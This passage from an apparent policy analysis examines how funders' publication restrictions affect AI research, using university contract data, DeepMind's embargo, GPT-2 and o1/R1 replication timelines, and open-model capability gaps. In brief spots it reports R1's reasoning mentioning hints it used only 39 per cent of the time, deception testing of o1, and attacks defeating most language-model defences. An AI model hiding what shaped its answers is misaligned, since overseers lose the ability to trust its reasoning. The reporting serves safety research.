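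For publication limits alone, universities had settled 72 cases from 2007. They renegotiated 45, accepted 20 as proposed and refused 7. Some universities had earlier persuaded officials to replace the defence clause with a thirty-day notice clause. Many universities worried even about terms that let a sponsor object to publication but not forbid it, because they might feel compelled to comply to protect future funding. An AI safety group that depends on one foundation for its next grant would face the same pressure, even if its researchers had the right to publish over an objection.

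Two universities accounted for 16 of the 18 acceptances of the defence clause in 2003–04. In 2007, thirteen universities received the clause and only three accepted it as proposed. All three had secure facilities and policies that allowed restricted work. A foundation that insisted on an approval clause would therefore probably find willing universities, but mostly ones already equipped for defence research, and these might not include the best group for studying drifting AI agents.

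Formal policies did not reliably predict what universities signed. All but one of the 20 universities had a policy against publication restrictions at the time of the first count, yet they accepted 29 such clauses unchanged. They said they did so reluctantly, when the work seemed valuable and unlikely to harm students or faculty. In the second count, some universities accepted a restriction for a project's first phase, but the scientists declined to continue under the same terms.

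These figures depend on which clauses each university judged troublesome. In 2007 the University of Maryland reported 33 relevant clauses and Texas A&M reported none. COGR and AAU suspected that universities left out clauses they had found acceptable, which would make acceptance look rarer than it was. The figures also exclude researchers who saw a restriction in a call for proposals and never applied, so they may undercount refusals.

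Negotiation could take months even when it succeeded. In the first count, universities recorded how long it took to settle 74 clauses. They settled 19 within a month, 33 in one to three months, and 22 in more than three months. One university spent seven months agreeing on publication terms for a multimillion-dollar subcontract, then learned that the Defense Department would not allow foreign nationals on the project. Three months would be an eighth of a two-year AI grant, and a laboratory that couldn't hire until the terms were settled might miss that year's students.

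### Refusals at MIT and the University of California

MIT refused $6.9 million from the Army for research on chemical agents, arguing that the work was fundamental research and had to be shared to be of value. The Army backed down, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. MIT could take that risk because it had many other sponsors. A small laboratory that depended on one foundation's grants would find it much harder to refuse a proportionate sum.

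In an earlier case, from 2002, the National Security Agency wanted to screen any foreigners working on a planned unclassified project at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The university's negotiator said the Defense Department had agreed to remove approval requirements from several other contracts, but the NSA would not give up its screening, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Researchers worry that fear of terrorism could muzzle science*. MIT turned down the award, which Times Higher Education put at $400,000. "The work will not be done at MIT," said MIT professor Sheila Widnall in The Harvard Crimson's *Sept. 11 Research Limits Draw Fire*, and she doubted that this served national security.

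Other universities received similar terms. Duke typically received one contract a year that required prepublication review of fundamental research, but it received four in the months after the September 2001 attacks, according to Brickley's *Contract conflicts*. Some of the restricted subjects had little to do with terrorism. Cornell turned down a Justice Department grant to study physical abuse of female students because the department wanted to approve the results, according to CAUT's *U.S. Seeks to Control Research*. The California Institute of Technology, however, allowed an Army laboratory to review a professor's work on computer simulation before publication.

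The University of California Academic Senate's *Report on Problematic Restrictive Clauses in Contracts, Grants and Gifts for Research* (2004) gives the faculty's reasons for resisting such terms. Under the position it describes, the university would refuse an approval clause even if the lead researcher was willing to accept one. A sponsor could review a manuscript but not delay it for an unreasonable or unlimited time. The university accepted that this could stop an individual from pursuing a chosen project, but thought that protecting open publication served the public and the faculty as a whole.

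The faculty's main example involved a private funder. In 1988 a drug company sponsored Betty Dong, a professor at the university's San Francisco campus, to compare its thyroid medicine with generic versions. The university signed a contract that let the company decide whether she could publish. She found that the generic drugs were equivalent, and the company blocked the study for six years until the Food and Drug Administration and others pressured it. California's legislature later urged the state's colleges to refuse such clauses.

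The faculty council also opposed attempts to bar researchers from taking tobacco money, saying that colleagues had no right to override an individual's choice of funder. Professors could therefore accept money from an unpopular sponsor, but could not let it veto publication of their results. A computer scientist could not have signed an AI foundation's clause requiring approval for hazardous papers, even if they agreed that such papers needed it.

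### How publication limits exclude foreign researchers

An approval clause can restrict foreign researchers even if it doesn't mention them. A university that accepts one can lose the fundamental research exclusion, and may then need export licences for some of its foreign students. COGR and AAU found that getting a licence could take from a few weeks to years.

Many sponsors also set explicit limits, such as asking for researchers' citizenship or requiring approval before a foreigner joined a project. These limits can also threaten the fundamental research exclusion. Two universities judged that a Defense Department fellowship might no longer qualify as fundamental research because every fellow needed a security clearance, although the department intended the research itself to be unclassified.

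Universities found limits on foreigners harder to negotiate than publication terms. Among awards whose negotiations had ended, in 2007 they refused 5 of the 20 with limits on foreigners and 7 of the 72 with publication limits. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a university can negotiate a shorter review period more easily than it can compromise on whether a student may enter the laboratory. The University of California Academic Senate objected that citizenship requirements violated the university's policy and anti-discrimination law, and kept the best-qualified people off projects.

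Such limits would affect a large part of AI research. In the early 2020s, temporary visa holders earned roughly 60 per cent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences, according to the National Science Foundation's annual survey of new doctorates. That field is the closest official category to AI, although it includes many other subjects. The figure excludes permanent residents, who generally don't need these licences.

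### The price of publishing

Scientists who value publishing may accept lower pay for a job that lets them do it. The economist Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), using job offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral training. He compared salaries with features of each job, including whether the employer would let the scientist publish.

A simple comparison of biologists would be misleading, because the ablest candidates may be offered both higher salaries and more freedom. Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person. In simplified form, he estimated

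$$\ln(\text{salary}_{ij}) = \alpha_i + \beta P_{ij} + \text{other features of the job},$$

where $P_{ij}$ equals 1 if employer $j$ would let scientist $i$ publish and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ captures everything that stays the same about the scientist, including ability. A negative $\beta$ means that the scientist's publishing offers paid less than the same person's other offers. Stern found a discount of roughly a quarter, but only after he allowed for differences between people.

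On that estimate, an employer that forbids publication would have to pay $120,000 to match a $90,000 job that allows it. A funder should not add a third to its grants on this basis, because the sample was a small group of biologists and jobs that allow publication may have other attractions, such as more choice of research subject. Stern also compared jobs with and without permission to publish, which is a much bigger difference than a six-month delay to one paper.

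The average may hide large differences between people. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral students how much extra pay they would need to take an industrial job that did not allow publication. A substantial share wanted no extra money, while others wanted much more. The question was hypothetical, and the students might have chosen differently if offered a real contract.

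A uniform bonus for accepting an approval clause would therefore overpay people who don't care about publishing, and might still be too small for those who do. People who plan to work in industry may be the cheapest to recruit, because they need publications less than future professors do. A foundation trying to keep a training method away from AI companies could therefore attract students who are about to join one.

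### Why early-career researchers bear more of the cost

The danger that *Nature*'s editor saw for young biologists arises partly because they have few papers. If a funder holds back one paper, a doctoral student with three loses a third of the record that an employer can read, while a professor with 60 loses little.

A short publication delay can cause a longer delay in getting a job. Suppose a student finishes a paper in September, the foundation holds it for six months, and university job applications close in December. The paper appears in March, too late for that hiring round, so the student may have to wait another year. If another group publishes the method in the meantime, the student also loses credit for developing it first. A supervisor can describe the secret work in a reference, but a hiring committee can't check it.

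Students also have little control over the terms, because a professor and the university sign the grant, often before the student arrives. COGR and AAU found that long negotiations could stop projects from hiring students and delay students' theses, while professors turned to other projects. In several cases from the second count, restrictions kept graduate students off a project.

A funder could exempt work that a student needs for a thesis, but students do much of the research in university laboratories, so the exemption might remove much of the clause's effect. In the imagined grant, the training method could easily be the subject of the main chapter of a doctoral thesis.

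### What AI researchers have told surveys

In autumn 2019, Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports answers from 524 researchers, about 17 per cent of those contacted. About 59 per cent of respondents agreed that machine learning institutions should conduct prepublication review to assess potential harms.

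This is weaker support for an approval clause than it sounds. The question covered research institutions, such as companies and universities, but not whether an outside funder should have a veto. Someone could reasonably want colleagues to check a paper for hazards and still refuse to let a programme officer stop it. People interested in ethics may also have been more willing to answer. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT's release, and opinions may have moved in either direction since.

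In 2019, Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 AI professionals in the United States for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. More than three quarters felt positive or neutral about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. The sample was small and the response rate low, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Zhang and colleagues found overwhelming opposition to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but much less to work on military logistics. A researcher might therefore refuse a defence grant because of what the military would do with the results, regardless of what the contract let her publish. University refusals can't show how common this is, because administrators usually make them over the terms of the grant.

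In April 2026 organisers said that hundreds of Google's AI researchers had signed a letter against making the company's systems available for classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The letter shows strong feelings among those who signed, but unlike a survey, it doesn't measure how many of their colleagues disagreed or didn't care.

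None of this evidence shows how many AI researchers would decline a grant because of a publication condition. Finding out would require presenting them with actual terms that specify who decides, how long a delay can last, and whether a student can include the result in a thesis.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

Google DeepMind's case partly makes up for that missing evidence, because the lab tightened its publication rules while employing researchers who had joined under looser ones. The Financial Times described the change in April 2025 after interviewing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

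*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reported that DeepMind's rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals before publication. The rules worked like an employer's approval clause and were mainly meant to stop competitors from benefiting from the company's research. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reported that one researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the paper that introduced the Transformer, the Google design on which most language models rely.

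Some of the withheld work was relevant to safety. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reported researchers' claims that DeepMind had held back findings about weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers also blocked some papers about other companies' vulnerabilities to avoid seeming hostile. A reviewer with a commercial interest may thus use the same approval process to suppress a warning and to protect a training method.

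DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a great deal of research. Some scientists told the Financial Times that they left directly because of the restrictions, and one thought a ban on publishing would ruin a research career. The sources were few and anonymous, so the report shows that some people left for this reason but not how many.

Nicholas Carlini described the same problem under his own name a few weeks earlier. He studies how attackers can make machine learning systems fail, and had worked at Google for seven years. He wrote in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025) that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through approval. He believed research on security flaws should be open by default.

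Carlini then joined Anthropic, another AI company that keeps much of its work secret. He understood that it would not publish how it trained its best models or designed products, but would publish safety research because safety should not be a competitive advantage. So he objected specifically to withholding security research. He also admitted that he had received special assurances and that being able to leave a good job was a privilege. A junior researcher with the same complaint might have stayed and published less.

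#### Departures in 2026

DeepMind lost many more prominent researchers the following year, but publication rules do not seem to have been the main cause. Nolan (2026) interviewed three current employees and a former employee for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. They blamed aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to get shares in competitors before those companies went public. They also described burnout and anger over military contracts. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs, startups, new data show* (2026) also pointed to low morale and the appeal of competitors' shares.

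Several of the people who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also withhold commercially valuable methods, so not every departure after April 2025 was necessarily a protest against secrecy. But the interviews don't rule out that secrecy contributed, since a researcher who has stopped publishing may find it easier to leave for money.

In autumn 2026 DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a contract term that restricted criticism of the company rather than scientific papers. The term barred them from criticising Google for life, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company would not enforce the term against people who left. Google removed the lifelong restriction for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged. British law already overrides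 such terms for some public-interest disclosures, but one employee feared that even an unenforceable ban would intimidate people. Universities had the same worry about sponsors that could object to a paper but not stop it.

### Who stays in the applicant pool

An approval clause might drive away people who need publications, but it might also attract people who already worry about misuse and want a funder that takes it seriously. A foundation sees only the people who apply, so it could easily mistake the first effect for the second.

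Suppose 40 qualified researchers would apply for an unrestricted grant, 30 who need publications and 10 who are mainly worried about misuse. The clause drives away half of the first group and attracts 5 new applicants who are also mainly worried about misuse. The foundation now has 30 applicants, and half of them are mainly worried about misuse, up from a quarter. Its staff may conclude that the clause has improved the applicant pool, although the foundation has lost 15 applicants and gained 5.

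These numbers are invented, but the evidence is stronger for losses than for gains. Universities have refused awards, some scientists accept lower salaries to publish, and some DeepMind researchers left over the rules. The evidence for gains is mostly the 2019 survey, in which people supported review without giving anything up. The size of either effect in AI grants is unknown.

The two groups also overlap. Carlini made security his career because he cared about it, and he wanted the results published for the same reason. A foundation that withheld every paper with some capability value could lose researchers like him, but it might keep them if it restricted only training code and promised to release measurements of failures.

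Even if an approval clause did attract more cautious applicants, the benefit would be limited. Researchers who fear misuse might hold back a dangerous method or consult others before releasing it, with or without a contract. The clause matters most for people who would otherwise publish against the reviewer's advice, who are also the most likely to take another funder's money. It could still help if cautious grantees were less likely to leak a restricted result, but a foundation could also select for caution by asking applicants how they would handle such a result.

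A funder could measure these effects by choosing its grantees first and then offering them a choice between the standard grant with a notice clause and a larger grant with an approval clause. Varying the extra payment at random would show how much money it takes for grantees to accept the approval clause. Recording career stage, visa status and research subject would show which grantees require the largest payment. Students would need to answer separately from their professors, because otherwise a professor could accept the extra money while a student gave up the publication.

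## Observations from AI: withheld methods and reviewed grants

Outsiders matched two of OpenAI's best-known restricted releases, GPT-2 after about six months and o1 after about four. In 2019, OpenAI described how it built GPT-2, a text generator, but withheld the largest trained version. In 2024, it sold access to o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, but kept the training method secret.

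### GPT-2 and the students who rebuilt it

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes and feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news, abuse and impersonations. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's account of how it released the sizes one at a time.

| 2019 | OpenAI | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| February | Announces GPT-2 and releases the smallest version (124 million parameters) | |
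| May | Releases the 355-million version | Researchers in Seattle describe GROVER, a news generator as large as the biggest GPT-2 |
| June | | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, says he has rebuilt the largest version, then decides not to release it |
| August | Releases the 774-million version | Two students at Brown University release their own 1.5-billion version |
| November | Releases the 1.5-billion version | |

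The students copied a published design, so the six months between February and August do not measure how long it takes to rediscover an idea. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to replicate. The two master's students had never worked on language models, and they needed about $50,000 worth of computing. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy complained that the documentation for Google's AI chips was so confusing that he had to solve many problems by trial and error. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) noted that he had not released his model for verification, so his own account is the only evidence for the June date.

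For roughly the last ten weeks of OpenAI's delay, anyone could download a similar model that the Brown students had released. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that motivated people could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did, and expected staged release to hinder mainly people with low or moderate skills. This expectation roughly matches Shevlane and Dafoe's middle zone.

OpenAI hoped to use the delay to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). It gave four research organisations early access to study detection, bias, extremist uses and how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation. Each agreement required extensive negotiation, and OpenAI concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. It also recognised that each extra partner made a leak more likely.

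*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets early access. Testers would then be less afraid of losing that access if they published unflattering results. Readers approved by a grantmaking foundation would have the same fear if the foundation also decided on their next grant.

OpenAI monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. This could mean that the delayed release worked or that the model was never very dangerous. OpenAI could not observe skilled criminals or governments well, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

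Withholding the model also hindered some defensive work. The GROVER team wanted to detect machine-written news, and found that the best detector of GROVER's articles was GROVER itself, which was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for the best alternative. The researchers had to build their own large generator to learn this, and a group with less computing power would have had to wait for OpenAI to release its model.

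OpenAI was "largely unable to retrieve statuses of replication efforts", so it could not tell how much protection the delay still provided. Leaks can also end a delay early. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

### From o1 to R1

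OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason, but it did not publish the details of the training and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, demonstrated a reasoning model on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released a stronger one, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the training.

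The central step is simple. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program scores each one, for instance by checking a mathematical result. If answer $i$ receives score $r_i$, its advantage over the rest of the group is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the number of answers and std is the standard deviation of their scores. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Over many questions, the model learned to write longer solutions and check its own work. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without any worked examples written by people.

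DeepSeek had published this formula in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so the company already had an important part of the method. The release of o1 added public proof that reinforcement learning on reasoning could produce a large improvement.

How long OpenAI's secrecy lasted depends on the start date used. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q*. Reuters later described the project behind o1 as Q* under a new name.

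| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First report of Q* | DeepSeek publishes its method | About 14 months |
| OpenAI releases the o1 preview | DeepSeek demonstrates a reasoning model | 69 days |
| OpenAI releases the o1 preview | DeepSeek publishes its method | 130 days |
| DeepSeek publishes its method | A Berkeley student reports reproducing the main effect on a small number puzzle | 4 days |

OpenAI's lead may thus have been much longer before the product appeared, when outsiders had little idea what it had found, than afterward. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from an institute that measures AI progress, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's success shows others that the effort is worthwhile. It gives another example from biology, where a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein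 structures, within seven months, although little information about the system was public.

The timing does not prove that o1 caused R1. DeepSeek may already have been close, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar method on the same day. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI also suspected that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but acknowledged that its web data might contain text from OpenAI's models.

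The distinction between rediscovering a method and learning that it is possible matters for the imagined grant. If the measurements that the programme officer wanted published include the improved agents, every company can learn from them that someone has halved the drift. Publishing only the drift in ordinary agents would reveal much less.

The earlier break-even calculation also applies to these dates. DeepSeek had a working method within 69 days, while researchers who relied on publication waited 130. If both kinds of delay matter equally and every developer had moved as fast as DeepSeek, withholding the method would have helped only if at least 47 per cent of safety researchers had access to it from the start. OpenAI gave outside testers early access to the model, but that is much less useful than knowing how to train one.

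### How far open models trail

More recent evidence compares closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have a strictly higher estimated score, the average gap grew to six months.

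In July, the UK AI Security Institute reported a similar range for hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, they performed like closed models released four and five months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

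| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | July 2026 | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and is for a newer model, GLM-5.3. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

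Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months where the questions were public, but by eight to ten where they were private. Developers of open models may train more heavily for well-known tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Part of the difference could also come from outside companies running the open models badly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claimed that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, despite the excitement about its scores. They thought newer open models could do many of the coding tasks that businesses pay for.

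The measurements show different trends. AISI's gap in hacking has narrowed from the six to ten months it found during most of 2025. Epoch AI's general gap was slightly wider than the three months it had reported the previous October, and in the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap had grown since R1. Earlier gaps could be much longer. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4.

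### Why the gap is a rough guide to one idea

A foundation needs to know how long developers would take to rediscover one method. A time gap between models combines that time with several others, and some of the differences lengthen the estimate and others shorten it.

Training takes time even when a company already knows what to do. Epoch AI gives three months as a plausible length for a new training run, so a four-month gap could consist of one month to rediscover a method and three months to use it. In the earlier break-even example, a rediscovery time of one month instead of four raises the access share needed from two thirds to eleven twelfths. A foundation that treated the whole gap as rediscovery time could therefore badly underestimate how many readers it had to approve.

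Money also affects the gap. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A poorer company may know a method as well as its rival does and still release a weaker model.

A company can narrow the gap with a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger one's answers, which passes on some abilities but not the methods that produced them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this. The gap may therefore be small even if nobody outside the leading company has rediscovered an idea behind its model. Such copying would be harder under the imagined grant, because the researchers could withhold the trained agents as well as the code.

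Release dates can also understate the leader's advantage, because companies may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never release it. Developers of closed models may catch up with one another sooner than open developers do. Google, for example, released a reasoning model 98 days after o1, a month before R1. All these comparisons cover only abilities that somebody else eventually matched, so they miss any method that no outsider has found.

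These errors don't cancel out predictably. The gaps suggest that a funder should not expect an important capability to stay exclusive for years, as public-key cryptography did, but the funder can't use them to decide whether to hold a particular paper for one month or six.

### Whether research agents shorten the delay

If AI research agents speed up rediscovery, even recent gaps will overstate how long a withheld method stays secret. Direct evidence of such a speedup is scarce. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in AI research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. It also noted that leading companies can run more of the best agents, which might widen those companies' lead over poorer rivals.

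The best evidence on working from partial information comes from computer security. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in its Firefox browser, it publishes the corrected code before all users have received the update, which shows where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such corrections to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each.

A redacted AI paper could give similar clues. If the imagined group described its method in general terms and withheld the code, an agent might fill in the rest. The agent has an easier task with a browser, though, because it can quickly check whether an attack works, whereas checking a training method may require many expensive experiments. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of generating scientific ideas to approach zero and testing to become the main constraint. A safety group at a university could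 then have many guesses about a withheld method but too little computing power to find the right one.

The shrinking gap in hacking skills doesn't settle the question either. Agents may have helped open developers catch up, but so may copied answers, more computing power or published methods. No study appears to have timed agents and people separately as they tried to rediscover the same withheld training method.

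### How much frontier work depends on grants

Grants fund very little of the development of the most advanced models, which limits what a publication condition can delay. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2026) attributed more than 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2025 to industry. The leading open and closed models in Epoch AI's early 2026 comparison all came from companies. As a rough estimate, grants pay for less than a tenth of frontier model development, though the true share could differ because companies sometimes receive public money and universities sometimes build models with corporate support.

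Spending appears to be similarly imbalanced. The US National Science Foundation says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI research of all kinds. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024.

Grants matter more for ideas, because universities still produce many of the most cited AI papers and companies use their results. FlashAttention, a way of running language models faster and with less memory, came from a Stanford group with federal research funding and spread quickly through the industry. A funder that withheld a result like that could slow many developers, at least until one of them rediscovered it.

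Independent safety research also relies heavily on grants, because much of it has no product to sell. In 2025 Coefficient Giving offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety proposals, which is a large sum for university safety groups, though small by the standards of an AI company.

This difference makes a publication condition poorly targeted. Suppose that 100 results would help companies build more capable systems, and 10 of them come from grant-funded groups. If every funder adopted an approval clause and reviewers identified and blocked all 10, companies would still have the other 90. If grants also paid for half of all safety research, the same clauses would subject half of it to review. A single foundation's clause would cover a smaller share of both kinds of research. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has counted AI results by funding source and use.

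### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence began requiring applicants to its grant programmes to complete an Ethics and Society Review before they could receive funding. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues reported the first year's results in *Ethics and society review* (2021).

After the institute judged a proposal's scientific merit, the researchers wrote a short statement about how the project might harm society and what they would do to reduce the danger. Academics from several fields read the statement and could accept it or ask the researchers to revise it. The institute released the money only after this process was complete.

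The panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones for further work. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, researchers' failure to consult certain people, dual use and unrepresentative data. The published account describes no project that lost its funding because of the review.

All 26 researchers who answered the survey said they would submit another project to the panel. Fifteen of them, or 58 per cent, said the review had influenced the design of their research. With so few answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 37 to 77 per cent. The survey asked researchers to judge their own behaviour, and those who disliked the process may have been less willing to reply. Nobody compared the projects with similar ones that had not been reviewed.

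Stanford has since extended the review to other funding programmes, but no published study appears to have examined the papers, code and models that the original 41 projects produced. Readers therefore can't tell whether the researchers kept their promises or whether the changes prevented any harm.

The experiment shows that AI researchers will accept a fairly light review as a condition of funding, but not that they would accept control over publication. The panel reviewed research plans and did not see the finished manuscripts. A researcher could promise to release a model carefully, but the panel had no power to block a paper two years later. The researchers also risked much less than a student would if a funder wanted to withhold a finished thesis chapter.

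An early review like this would probably have missed the entangled result in the imagined grant, but the panel could have asked the researchers to agree in advance on how they would handle one.

### What outsiders did with published safety work

The safety side of the comparison has fewer dated examples, but outsiders have often found serious faults in published safety methods. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against images altered to fool AI systems, all from papers just accepted by ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on a weakness that made standard attacks fail without making the systems secure. The researchers broke six of those seven completely and the other partly, and posted their results before the conference began.

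If a funder had restricted those nine papers for a year, companies might have spent that year relying on defences that did not work. Approved readers could also have found the faults, but only if they had included people as good at breaking defences as these three. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Carlini and researchers from several AI companies, suggests that the problem persists. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 language-model defences they tested.

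Released tools allow similar checks. In July 2024 Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Safety researchers hoped to use such tools to detect and control dangerous behaviour. Six months later a Stanford-led group tested some of them in *AxBench* (2025) and found that instructing the model in words steered its behaviour better than the autoencoders did. DeepMind's own safety researchers reported disappointing results that March and gave the approach lower priority. The Stanford-led group could not have run its test with only a paper describing the tools.

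Published safety research has also helped capabilities, and human feedback is only the best-known case. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. They wanted to understand how models work, partly to make them safer. Within a year, academics designing a faster alternative to the Transformer used a test based on induction heads to find out what their design lacked, and then improved it. The designers of Mamba, a more successful alternative, used the same kind of test.

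A safety reviewer at Anthropic could hardly have predicted this in 2022, because the paper explained existing models and proposed no new ones. Withholding it might have slowed the alternative designs slightly, but would also have deprived outside safety researchers of an explanation of one of the best-understood mechanisms inside a language model.

Direct preference optimisation had a more balanced effect. A Stanford group published it in 2023 as a simpler way to train models on human preferences, without a separate reward model. Because it made training cheaper, small groups could study and modify a model's behaviour, and companies such as Meta used it to improve their products. Holding back the code would have delayed both uses.

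#### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared how long withholding the same AI result delayed capability developers and safety researchers. The o1 case comes closest to providing the dates for such a comparison. Competing companies had reasoning models within about ten weeks, while outside safety researchers could not read o1's full reasoning. Even Apollo Research, which tested o1 for deceptive behaviour before its release, saw only summaries.

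Researchers could study full reasoning on their own machines once other developers released open-weight models. Alibaba released one 77 days after o1, and R1 followed at 130 days. Safety researchers at Anthropic soon tested whether R1's written reasoning revealed what had influenced its answers. When R1 used hints they had put in the questions, its reasoning mentioned doing so only 39 per cent of the time.

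Going by these dates, secrecy delayed outside safety researchers by at least as long as it delayed DeepSeek. But the dates only show when people gained access, not how much safety work the delay prevented. Some researchers would have been busy with other projects anyway, while others might have found an important problem in the first week.

Google DeepMind could provide better evidence from its six-month embargo on certain papers. It knows when each paper was ready, when it appeared and which employees could read it before then. An independent auditor could check whether rivals published the same result during the embargo, and ask outside safety researchers what they would have done with the paper if they had read it sooner.
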